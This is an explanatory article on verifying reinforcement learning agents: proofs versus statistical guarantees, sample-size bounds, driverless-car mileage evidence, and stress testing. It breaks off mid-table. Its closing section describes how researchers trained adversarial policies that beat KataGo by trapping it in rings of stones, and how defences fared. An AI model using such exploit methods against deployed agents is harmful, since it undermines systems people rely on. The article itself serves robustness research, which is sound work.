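# Verifying the safety of reinforcement learning agents: the limits of statistical and computation-heavy methods

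## What does it mean to verify a reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Engineers use it to control robots, steer cars, play games and plan medical treatment. Verifying an agent means proving that it has a stated property for every input in some set, which may be infinite, or finding an input for which the property fails. The property is usually safety, which Landers and Doryab (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, informally describe as nothing "bad" ever happening. They also describe liveness, which requires that something good eventually happens, such as a car reaching its destination.

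### The agent and its environment

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent receives the state, a description of its situation, and picks an action. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent, then returns a new state and a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards over time, usually counting later rewards less than earlier ones.

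For a small problem, the agent can keep a table with one entry for each state-action pair. A table for chess would need to cover about 10^120 states, and a robot arm has a continuum of them, so deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network. The network generalises from the states used in training to other states. However, Landers and Doryab note that inspecting the network's structure does not reveal how it reaches its decisions.

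A convenient example is a pendulum, a pole that turns about one end, with a motor at the pivot that can push it left or right. The state is the pole's angle from upright and its angular velocity. A neural network takes both as input and outputs a push, physics determines the next angle and velocity, and the reward is highest when the pole stands upright and still. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 units to balance such a pole with three actions: push left, push right or do nothing. Their pole starts within 0.05 of upright, with a speed of at most 0.05 in either direction, and it fails when it leaves the range of angles and speeds from which it could recover. Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, used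 an already trained policy for a harder version, in which the agent must first swing the pole up.

Write s for the state, π for the policy and T for the environment, so that T(s, a) is the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s. Putting the policy's own choice in the place of a gives the closed loop:

s' = f(s) = T(s, π(s))

In this equation, the trained agent and its environment form one system, and the starting state determines the whole trajectory s, f(s), f(f(s)) and so on. A safety claim is therefore about f, not just the network. If the same network controls a longer pole, f changes and any earlier proof no longer applies. The equation also assumes that the policy and environment are deterministic. Bacci and Parker's policy is not, because it draws each action from probabilities that vary with the state, so a single starting state can lead to as many as 3^6 = 729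 action sequences within six steps.

### Safety and reward

A safety claim needs a starting set, an unsafe set and a horizon. The claim is that no trajectory from the starting set enters the unsafe set within the horizon. For the pendulum, the starting set might be every angle and velocity between −0.05 and 0.05, the unsafe set any lean beyond 0.2 radians, and the horizon 50 steps. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) prove safety for a fixed number of steps, but they concede that this is clearly weaker than forward invariance, which requires a set of safe states that the system never leaves.

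High average reward does not imply safety, because a rare failure barely lowers the average but disproves a claim that every trajectory is safe. For example, a policy that drops the pole and earns nothing from one start in a thousand, but earns 100 from all the others, still averages 99.9.

Real agents show much larger gaps. Wu and colleagues simulated a drone flying in a vertical plane past five fixed obstacles. A standard method that penalises safety violations during training (PPO-Lag) earned an average reward of 405, but its policy stayed safe from only 83.4% of sampled starts. Their own method, which trains a set of controllers so that their safety can be proved and picks one according to the starting state, earned 401. It stayed safe from every sampled start, and a proof covered the first 50 steps. They measured safety on ten million sampled points but averaged reward over only ten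 episodes, with standard deviations of 20 to 30, so the rewards could not distinguish the safe drone from the unsafe one. In a lane-following task, safety reduced the reward. The provable controller earned 214, while every rival earned more than 300 and stayed safe from over 99.9% of sampled starts.

### One decision and a whole trajectory

Much of the work on verifying policies examines a single decision, which *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls step-wise verification. The verifier is given a region of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and checks whether any input in the region produces a forbidden output. In the survey's example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead and slightly noisy distance readings, and the network must not choose "forward" for any reading within the noise. This check doesn't require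 a model of the environment, so general-purpose tools for verifying neural networks can perform it. Multi-step verification instead examines which states the system can reach as the policy and the environment interact over time.

A simplified pendulum shows how far apart the two can be. Let θ be the angle in radians, ω the angular velocity and u the push, which cannot exceed 1 in either direction, and let each step update them as follows:

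θ' = θ + 0.1ω

ω' = ω + θ + 0.1u

The θ term in the second line represents gravity, which pulls a leaning pole further over. Suppose a policy always pushes at full strength towards upright, with u = −1 when the pole leans right (θ > 0) and u = +1 when it leans left. This policy passes the step-wise check "never push the pole away from upright" in every state.

When this pole starts at rest at θ = 0.05, it swings through upright and reaches 0.085 on the other side at step 12. Then it swings back. The policy ignores velocity, so it keeps pushing the pole even when it is already returning, and the pole reaches upright too fast. By step 30 it leans more than 0.1, where gravity outweighs the strongest push, and is still moving outwards. A proof of safety for 40 steps would have been correct, even though the pole passes 0.2 and enters the unsafe set at step 42.

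The policy u = −20θ − 6ω brings the pole to rest from the same starting state without ever pushing harder than 1, so that state was recoverable. But this policy sometimes pushes outwards to slow the pole as it returns (at θ = 0.01 and ω = −0.06 it gives u = +0.16), so it fails the step-wise check that the dangerous policy passes. A better check could take velocity into account, but finding the right one requires answering the multi-step question of where the closed loop goes.

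Marzari and colleagues note that a policy may be robust at every time step and still violate safety as errors compound over a long horizon. According to Landers and Doryab, this happens because each output of the network affects its later inputs. A verifier therefore has to reason about a series of linked decisions, and in the worst case the computation required grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

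### What a guarantee asserts

The terms "sound" and "complete" describe a verification method, while "statistical" and "deterministic" describe the guarantee it produces.

| Term | Meaning | What it amounts to for the pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | The method never declares an unsafe system safe, provided its model is right. | If the tool returns "safe for 50 steps", no start in the box leads to a fall within 50 steps. |
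| Complete | Given enough time, the method always reaches a verdict. | The tool ends with "safe" or with a start from which the pole falls, and never with "unknown". |
| Statistical guarantee | A bound on the probability of failure holds with stated confidence, given assumptions about how the tests were sampled. | With 99% confidence, a start drawn at random from the box leads to a fall within 50 steps at most once in 1,000 times. |
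| Deterministic guarantee | A statement holds for every state and disturbance in a stated set, with no probability attached. | From every start in the box, the pole stays within 0.2 radians of upright for 50 steps. |

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that always returned "unknown" would be sound. Many practical methods are sound but not complete, because they replace the exact set of possible outputs with a simpler and larger one, such as an interval. If the larger set overlaps the unsafe set, the system may be unsafe or the approximation may just be too loose. Wu and colleagues tested a PPO-Lag policy on a drone among moving obstacles, and it stayed safe from 99.6% of sampled starts. Their verifier could not prove 50-step safety for any of the regions into which they had divided the starting set, but the failed proofs alone do not show that the policy was unsafe.

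Some results about probability are not statistical. Bacci and Parker proved that their pendulum's probability of failing within six steps is at most 0.057 from any state in the starting box. The randomness comes from the policy's choice of actions. The bound has no confidence level because it does not rest on a sample of trials. Bacci and Parker did sample the network, 1,000 points at a time, to decide where to divide the state space more finely. But they computed the bounds by exact optimisation over whole regions, so an unlucky sample could loosen the bound without making it false.

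To sort the methods, Marzari and colleagues use three axes:

- Paradigm: formal or probabilistic.
- Temporal scope: step-wise or multi-step.
- Strength of guarantee: from sound and complete, through sound only, to probabilistic.

The survey's conclusion replaces strength with the verification objective, such as robustness or safety, as an axis. The survey's comparison of tools is lopsided, with only three multi-step entries. The label "probabilistic" covers both methods that sample trajectories and methods that propagate bounds on probabilities, so it can group a proof like Bacci and Parker's with an estimate from test runs.

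### The three-part criticism and its sources

Nasir and Zenati opened their August 2025 proposal for a new method by criticising three existing approaches: safe reinforcement learning, which constrains the agent during training; robust reinforcement learning, which trains it against an adversary; and formal verification. These approaches, they write, "often rely on statistical assumptions, are computationally intensive", or do not give a clear, intuitive picture of the policy's global behaviour and how it might fail. They argue that a framework with deterministic, interpretable and formal guarantees is missing, and propose to provide one using maps of where neighbouring trajectories separate.

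The claim is worded loosely, with "often" and "or", so a method needs only one of the faults to count as an example. A slow deterministic proof would confirm the claim as well as a fast statistical estimate would, so each of the three criticisms has to be tested separately.

Nasir and Zenati cite three works for the criticism, which together support the claim about heavy computation but little else. Only the paper by Wu and colleagues concerns verification. Nasir and Zenati mistakenly list it among methods that give "probabilistic guarantees". Wu and colleagues aim for "strict deterministic safety guarantees over a finite horizon", and they also criticize earlier work as statistical. Their paper does support the claim about computation. They call one part of their training procedure computationally intensive because, as the horizon lengthens, it needs more memory than a typical graphics processor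 has. They reduce the problem by verifying the horizon in stages, but for their most complex drone, which has twelve state variables, the proof still covers only 15 steps.

*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) reviews methods that learn from a fixed log of past interactions. It reports that estimates of a policy's performance from logged data are still too unreliable for confident predictions, and that researchers rely too heavily on simulator runs. This statistical weakness affects estimates of reward, not proofs of safety.

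*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas et al., 2024) surveys ways to attack agents and to harden them by training against attacks. The current revision mentions that these defences are computationally demanding and lists explainability among the next steps for the field. Both remarks are about making agents more robust, not about how much computation it takes to prove an agent safe or what such a proof leaves out.

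Nasir and Zenati cite Bacci and Parker as a second example of probabilistic guarantees, and in this case the description fits. The result also illustrates how much computation such guarantees can require, since it took about 70 minutes to cover six steps of a system with two state variables. Bacci and Parker do print a heat map of their policy's action probabilities over part of the pendulum's state space, which somewhat weakens the criticism that such methods provide no picture, although the map doesn't show where the actions lead.

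The later survey by Marzari and colleagues provides better support for all three charges. They observe that early probabilistic methods relied on restrictive assumptions about noise or dealt mainly with classification, and they identify scalability as the main bottleneck in multi-step verification. They also argue that engineers who know where in the state space a policy fails can retrain it there or build in a recovery manoeuvre, which they can't do with only a "safe" or "unsafe" verdict.

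## How many safe trials does a statistical guarantee need?

The most direct way to test a policy is to run the closed loop many times from random starts and count the failures. Suppose that each run fails with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. Then n runs all succeed with probability (1−p)^n. A large p makes such a clean record unlikely, so after n successes a tester can exclude, with 95% confidence, every p for which

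(1−p)^n < 0.05

When p is small, ln(1−p) is close to −p, so the largest p not ruled out at 95% confidence after n safe runs is about −ln(0.05)/n, or 3/n. A thousand safe runs therefore support a failure probability of at most 0.3%, and a million support three in a million. The confidence level describes the procedure, not p. Whatever the true p, a tester has at most a 5% chance of seeing a clean record and stating a bound that is too low. Higher confidence takes relatively few extra runs because the required number grows with the logarithm of 1/(1 − confidence level). At 99% the 3 becomes 4.6, so a tester who wants to claim that the pendulum falls from at most one random start in 1,000 needs 4,603 runs without a fall.

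For a failure rate of r per hour, the chance of t hours without a failure is e^(−rt), and the same reasoning gives r ≤ 3/t. A target of 10^−9 failures per hour then requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), long before anyone applied it to neural networks. They took a target failure probability of 10^−9 for a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than 10^−9 per hour. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in 10^10 hours. A single copy under test would take about 1.14 million years on average to fail, and with 10,000 copies the first failure would still take 114 years. Repairing bugs during testing doesn't help much. In one program they examined, the failure probability per input fell from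 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs alone would take about another 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for a slow system that engineers can test much faster than it normally runs. They ruled it out for flight control, where computers already work near their capacity. A simulated agent fits the exception better. If a simulator runs 1,000 times faster than real time and 1,000 copies run in parallel, 3 billion hours of experience take about four months. The bound applies to the simulator, and to the real system only as far as the two agree.

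### What a clean record can hide

Suppose a policy fails from every state in a small region and succeeds from all others, and a random start has a 0.01% chance of landing in that region. A test with 1,000 random starts would record no failures with probability 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. The testers could then report an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. That bound would be correct, since the true rate is thirty times smaller, even though the policy is certain to fail from some states.

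Small risks add up over many steps. If each step has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in a million steps is 1 − (1 − 10^−6)^1,000,000, or about 63%. A controller that acts ten times a second takes a million steps in about 28 hours.

Sampling would have produced Bacci and Parker's pendulum bound of 0.057 much faster than their 70-minute proof. A computer can run 52 random six-step trials almost instantly, and if none fails, they support the same bound with 95% confidence. But the proof bounds the failure probability from every start in the box, while the trials only bound the average over starts. A policy that always fell from 5% of the starts and never from the rest would satisfy the average bound but violate the proved one.

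### Counting failures and averaging outcomes

Most tests of any size produce some failures. The Clopper–Pearson bound handles them exactly. After k failures in n runs, the upper limit ε on the failure probability is the solution of

Σ C(n,i) ε^i (1−ε)^(n−i) = δ, summed over i from 0 to k

Here C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n, and 1−δ is the confidence. The left side is the probability that a policy with failure probability ε would fail k times or fewer. With k = 0, the equation reduces to (1−ε)^n = δ, the zero-failure bound. At 95% confidence, one failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and ten failures raise it to about 17/n. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes this method as the tightest way to judge a design on data held back from training. The test runs are random and the policy is fixed. The guarantee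 covers that policy's failure probability over the distribution that produced the runs.

Hoeffding's inequality is looser but more general, since it applies to the average of any quantity with known limits, such as a cost or the share of time spent near an obstacle. For a quantity between 0 and 1, the true mean exceeds the sample mean by more than

√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

with probability at most δ. For rare failures this is wasteful. After 1,000 safe runs, Hoeffding's bound at 95% confidence is 3.9%, against 0.3% for Clopper–Pearson. To support a failure probability of 0.1%, a tester would need 1.5 million safe runs instead of 3,000.

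*Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (Clement, Farsang and colleagues, 2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality only to assess performance, which suits it better. A neural network proposes a sequence of control inputs, and a filter replaces the proposal with a stored backup plan whenever it fails a check. The backup plan makes the system provably safe, under assumptions that include an exact model. The statistics cover only how often the filter accepts the network's proposals on average and how much the control cost differs from that of a slower conventional controller. Across four benchmarks, the filter accepted between 97.2% and 99.1% of proposals. The randomness comes from the choice of test episodes, so a sampling error could mislead an engineer about control cost without endangering the system.

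Statistical model checking applies the same counting to a formal model of the environment. Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking*, begin with a Markov decision process, which lists the states, the available actions and the probabilities of the states that may follow each action. On its own, such a model doesn't determine how likely a crash is, because that depends on the actions. Once a trained network picks the action in every state, only the environment's noise remains, and the model becomes a Markov chain that a computer can simulate. The fraction q' of simulated runs with the desired property then estimates the true probability q. Hoeffding's inequality, applied in both directions, gives

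P(|q' − q| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

so 18,445 runs locate q to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. That number doesn't depend on how many states the model has, whereas the standard exact algorithms need the whole state space. Gros and colleagues tried the method on Racetrack, in which a vehicle on a grid must reach a goal without hitting a wall and its attempts to accelerate sometimes fail. Some of their networks turned out to be highly unsafe even though the usual measures of training progress gave no sign of it.

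In this setting the noise is random, while the policy, the model and the initial state are fixed, so the guarantee covers the model's behaviour from that initial state. Its error bound is absolute, and an error of 0.01 either way is useful for a crash probability of 0.2 but worthless for one of 10^−6. Gros and colleagues acknowledge that the number of samples may become very large when the event is rare.

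### The scenario approach and its two probabilities

In the scenario approach, engineers use the sample to choose the design as well as to judge it. They draw N scenarios, such as records of wind, and pick the best design that stays safe in all of them. The zero-failure bound no longer applies, because the design has a clean record by construction. The correction depends on how much freedom the engineers had. Suppose that the problem is convex, which means roughly that any blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable, and that the design has d adjustable numbers. Then the number of scenarios must satisfy

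Σ C(N,i) ε^i (1−ε)^(N−i) ≤ β, summed over i from 0 to d−1

With d = 1, this is the zero-failure bound again. The resulting guarantee has one probability inside another:

P[ P(a new scenario violates the design) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − β

The outer probability concerns the N scenarios that the engineers drew. An unlucky draw might contain only calm days and lead to a design that fails often, and β limits the chance of this. The inner probability concerns the next scenario, after the design is final, and ε is the highest probability of violation that the guarantee permits.

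Lowering β takes far fewer additional scenarios than lowering ε. With d = 10 and ε = 1%, a β of 5% takes about 1,600 scenarios. Reducing β to one in a million only doubles that, to about 3,300, while reducing ε to 0.1% multiplies the number by ten. A report can therefore quote 99.9999% confidence after only about twice as many scenarios as 95% would take. This is confidence that at most 1% of future scenarios violate the design, but a reader may take it for near-certainty that the system is safe. In 10,000 later runs, 100 violations would be consistent with the guarantee. Even reducing β to zero would not rule them out, because a sample of N scenarios usually contains no example of an event much rarer than 1/N.

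The convex theorem doesn't apply to neural policies, and even if it did, its bound would be useless with thousands or millions of weights in place of d. Pick-to-Learn, which Paccagnan and colleagues describe, avoids both problems. It trains the policy on a small part of the data, finds the remaining example on which the policy does worst, adds it to the training data and repeats until the policy satisfies the property on all the remaining examples. The bound depends on how many examples training needed. If a few dozen out of thousands were enough, the rest in effect serve as a test set that nobody had to set aside beforehand. The data points are still random, and the guarantee still covers a new one from the same source.

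Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, apply the idea to agents whose environment has no known model. They use sampled trajectories to construct two nested regions of apparently safe states, one for a stricter violation level and one for a looser level. A generative network then produces new states between the two boundaries, where there is the least evidence, and the agent trains on them. This narrows the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the probability of violation. Prashant and Easwaran assume that trajectories in deployment follow the same distribution as the sampled ones.

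### Conformal prediction

With the methods above, a tester fixes a limit and estimates how often runs cross it. With conformal prediction, the tester looks for a limit that runs seldom cross. Each of n calibration runs gets a score, such as the pole's greatest lean in 50 steps, and the tester sorts the scores and takes the k-th smallest, having chosen k in advance. With confidence 1−δ, a new run exceeds that score with probability at most ε, where

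Σ C(n,j) ε^j (1−ε)^(n−j) = δ, summed over j from 0 to n−k

This is the Clopper–Pearson equation, with the n−k runs above the limit counted as failures. If the greatest lean in 1,000 runs is 0.15 radians, we can be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of new runs will lean further. The 990th-lowest score gives a tighter limit, but at the same confidence, up to 1.7% of new runs may exceed it.

A common version of the guarantee has one probability instead of two. If the n calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new score is equally likely to take any rank among the n+1. The probability that it exceeds the k-th smallest calibration score is therefore at most 1 − k/(n+1), or one in 1,001 for the highest of 1,000. This bound is an average over all the calibration sets that the tester might have drawn, so new runs can exceed the limit from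 one particular set more often than the bound states.

*Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (Xu, Serry and colleagues, 2025) shows where a statistical guarantee can fill a gap in a proof. For a simple model of a car, the paper computes a chain of sets leading to the car's target and proves that from any state in one set, some permitted input leads into the next. It then trains a neural network to steer the car through the chain. The proof guarantees that a suitable input exists but leaves open whether the network will choose it, so the paper uses conformal prediction to assess the network.

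These bounds need independent or exchangeable runs from the same source as the runs they are meant to cover, but the distribution of runs does not have to follow a bell curve or any other particular shape. Nasir and Zenati's complaint about statistical assumptions therefore applies to how the runs are sampled.

Sampling can also give guarantees that aren't statistical. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes statistical guarantees from those that use Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast a quantity can change. Suppose a sampled start keeps the pole 0.1 radians clear of the unsafe set, and this margin changes by at most 100 times any change in the start. Every start within 0.001 of the sampled one is then certain to be safe. A grid of 2,500 such samples would cover the pendulum's two-dimensional starting box, whose sides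 are 0.1. For a system with twelve state variables, like the most complex drone that Wu and colleagues verified, the same spacing would take more than 10^20 samples. A random test needs no more runs in twelve dimensions than in two, which is the main reason to accept its weaker guarantee.

### What driverless mileage has established

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND examined whether test driving could show that driverless cars are safe. American driving results in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure bound, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* quotes this figure from their study. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

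Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer. RAND estimated 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement, according to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020). Over that distance, human drivers would have about 54 deaths and the safer fleet about 44. Chance alone moves a count of 44 up or down by six or seven, so the gap is only just wide enough for 95% confidence. *Automated Driving System Safety* criticises this calculation for using the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. Exact methods avoid that inaccuracy, but they can't compensate for driving too few miles.

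Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar roads in the same areas, using exact Poisson and Clopper–Pearson intervals.

| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
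| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The sample is large enough for all three. Even in the last row, which implies about three crashes where the benchmark predicts 58, chance does not explain the difference. An exact 95% interval around a count of three extends to about nine, or 0.03 per million miles, still far below the benchmark's 0.21.

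At the national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles. This is only a rough comparison because the national rate includes freeways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out. Even with no deaths over that distance, the data would barely show that Waymo's cars do no worse than human drivers. A single death would raise the 95% upper limit on their death rate to about 1.75 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate. Waymo gives no separate figure for fatal crashes and acknowledges that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

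Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) have checked the overall result with a different method. Raw crash counts are not comparable, because companies must report even trivial contacts while people leave many crashes unreported. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read the description of each incident from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. By this standard, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers in the same areas. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, with 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. The data contained no fatal crashes, but zero deaths in 50 million miles only rule out rates above 6 per 100 million miles, which is more than five times the national average.

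Results for single cities can rest on very few crashes. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but Collision Repair Mag notes that the cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Human drivers across the study's four cities had about four crashes per million miles. At that rate, the Austin mileage would produce about two crashes, so one more or one fewer would have changed the result greatly.

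The software also changed while these miles were being driven. Waymo pools all its software releases to get a larger sample, and relies on separate evaluations to approve each new one. Its record is strong evidence about the fleet's average performance so far, but much weaker evidence about the policy in a particular release, which is what a verifier has to judge.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a mailing list for safety engineers, replies to Kalra and Paddock that nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions, so engineers have some confidence in it before the first mile, and what matters is how much the driving adds. A Bayesian calculation shows how much it can add. Suppose engineers consider two possibilities equally likely: the system meets the target of 10^−9 failures per hour, or it has a flaw that causes 10^−5 failures per hour. A flawed system would survive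 300,000 hours only 5% of the time, so after 300,000 hours without a failure, the probability that the system meets the target rises from 50% to 95%. This takes 34 years of operation instead of 340,000. The reduction comes entirely from the prior belief that no flaw of intermediate size exists, and the driving provides almost no evidence for that belief.

### Searching for rare failures

In ordinary random testing, nearly all runs are uneventful. With importance sampling, testers make dangerous conditions common and then correct for the change. Suppose that wind gusts follow a normal distribution and a drone crashes whenever a gust exceeds five standard deviations. Ordinary simulation would produce one crash in about 3.5 million runs. If the tester draws gusts from a distribution centred on five standard deviations instead, half the runs end in a crash.

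To recover the true rate, the tester gives each run a weight:

w(x) = (natural probability density of gust x) / (density of x in the test)

The estimate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs. A gust of five standard deviations is far more common in the test than in nature, so a crash in such a gust counts as only 3.7 millionths of a crash. On average, the weights cancel this distortion exactly, as long as every gust that can cause a crash has some chance of appearing in the test. Estimating the crash probability with a relative standard error of 10% then takes about 570 runs, compared with about 350 million ordinary runs.

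This saving depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose that equally strong gusts from the opposite direction also crash the drone. A test centred on one direction will practically never include the other, so its estimate will be half the true risk, and the results will vary too little to reveal the error. A tester could guard against this by drawing a tenth of the gusts from the natural distribution, but those runs find a hidden failure region no faster than ordinary tests do. A bound that holds wherever the failures lie therefore still takes at least as many runs as the 3/n rule requires.

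Adaptive stress testing treats the search for failures as a learning problem. A second program, often another reinforcement learning agent, controls the disturbances, such as gusts, sensor errors or the movements of other cars. It earns reward for bringing the system closer to failure and loses reward for choosing unlikely disturbances. Over many runs it learns which sequences cause failures, and it returns the most probable one it has found. This can take far fewer runs than waiting for the same sequence to occur by chance.

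A tester can't calculate the failure rate from a failure found this way, because the rate is the total probability of all sequences that end in failure, including those the search never tried. If the search finds no failures, the tester can't apply the 3/n bound either, because each run depends on the results of earlier ones and the disturbances no longer follow their natural distribution.

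## When do the assumptions behind statistical guarantees fail?

The 3/n bound and similar bounds assume that the test runs are independent, that they come from the same distribution as runs in deployment, that the policy stays fixed, that the simulator behaves like the real environment, and that nobody has used the test results to choose the policy. A reinforcement learning agent can violate all of these assumptions, because it learns, changes its environment and usually trains mostly in a simulator.

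### Independent runs and unused test data

Test runs are often not independent because they share conditions. Suppose a tester flies a simulated drone 1,000 times without a crash, in ten wind patterns with 100 runs each. If the wind pattern alone decides whether the drone crashes, the tester has only ten independent trials, and the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 26% instead of 0.3%. Reusing ten random seeds with a deterministic policy has the same effect, since each seed reproduces the same run. The steps within a run also depend on one another, so a tester has to count whole runs, rather than steps, as trials.

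Choosing a policy by its test results can also invalidate a statistical guarantee. Training produces a series of saved versions, or checkpoints, and engineers tend to keep the one that performs best. Suppose that 100 checkpoints each fail in 1% of runs, and that each is tested on a separate set of 400 runs. Any one checkpoint has only a 1.8% chance of showing no failures, but the chance that at least one of the 100 shows none is 84%. Engineers who keep that checkpoint and apply the zero-failure bound will report a failure probability of at most 0.75%. Their risk of making this false claim is 84%, although they state it as 5%.

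Engineers can easily correct for this if they know how many candidates they compared. Dividing the permitted 5% error among 100 candidates raises the bound from 3/n to 7.6/n. They can also test the winner on fresh runs, which restores the 3/n bound. But if the winner fails and they go back to training, the next candidate needs its own fresh runs or another correction.

### The wrong policy or the wrong simulator

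A statistical guarantee applies to the policy that was tested, and an agent that keeps learning after the test changes its policy. Even without further learning, the tested policy may differ from the one in use. For example, if a policy chooses its actions at random according to their probabilities, a tester may simplify it by always taking the most probable action. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, compared the two versions on a simplified version of Crazy Climber, a game in which the player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects. The agent never collided with anything when it always took the most probable action, but it was certain to collide eventually when it chose actions at random. There was no time limit, so the result doesn't mean that collisions were frequent.

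Simulator errors are a more familiar problem. *L1-DRAC* (Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan, 2025) suggests that errors in the model of a system's dynamics are perhaps the largest source of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in training or testing and those in use. It also lists differences in starting conditions, and differences between the policy that gathered the training data and the one engineers deploy. Training can make simulator errors matter more, because it favours whatever earns reward. If a simulator understates how far a car skids, the agent may learn to corner at speeds that are safe only in the simulator.

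### How a policy shapes the states it meets

An image classifier has no influence on which photographs people show it. An agent's actions, by contrast, help to determine its next state. If T now stands for the probability of the next state, a trajectory has probability

P(s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …) = p(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · T(s₁|s₀, a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · …

The policy π chooses the action at every step, so retraining it changes the distribution of runs even if the starting states and the environment stay the same.

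Suppose a warehouse robot can reach the loading bay by two aisles. It takes the left aisle in 99.9% of runs and never crashes there. In the right aisle, where it had little practice, it crashes half the time. Its overall failure rate is 0.05%, so it has a 61% chance of completing 1,000 test runs without a crash. Those crash-free runs would give an upper bound of 0.3% on its failure rate, which is correct. Engineers then retrain the robot to save a few seconds, and it starts taking the right aisle in 90% of runs. It now crashes in 45% of runs, 150 times the bound, although it drives as well in each aisle as before. Even without retraining, the robot would crash in half its runs if a pallet blocked the left aisle and sent it down the right one every time.

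Part of an old bound survives if the change is small at every step. Suppose that the old and new policies, given the same random numbers, choose the same action with probability at least 1−α in every state. Over H steps their runs stay identical with probability at least (1−α)^H, so

new failure probability ≤ old failure probability + 1 − (1−α)^H

With α = 1% and 50 steps, the extra term is 39.5%. Keeping it below 0.1% requires the policies to choose different actions at no more than about one step in 50,000. The same inequality covers a change in the environment, with α as the largest probability that a step leads to a different next state. The inequality gives a worst case, and many changes do no harm, but engineers can't identify those changes from the old test runs alone.

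### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

An agent's environment includes its opponents, who can look for its weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tried to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. It has beaten ELF OpenGo, an older program that won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals.

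Wang and colleagues froze KataGo's network and trained an adversary in games against it. They could submit any position to the network but could not see its weights. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary trained first against early versions of KataGo and then, as it improved, against stronger ones with more search. The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by tricking it into ending the game too soon.

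The researchers blocked that trick and repeated the attack. The new adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary loses to amateurs, but according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, it won 97.3% of games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, which is enough for superhuman play. With ten million steps per move, KataGo still lost 72% of games.

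A bound computed from games against professionals would have been valid, but only for opponents who play like professionals, and such opponents hardly ever build this trap.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small fraction of its self-play games from positions typical of the attack. By May 2023 this defence seemed to work. The project's website reports that the new network beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games, even without search. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against a network that had the same defence and used 4,096 search steps.

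Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024): KataGo's extra positions, nine alternating rounds of training an attacker and a defender, and a different network design called a vision transformer. They trained new adversaries against each defence.

| Defended program | New attack | Search steps per move by the defender | Games won by the attacker |
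|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring of stones | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
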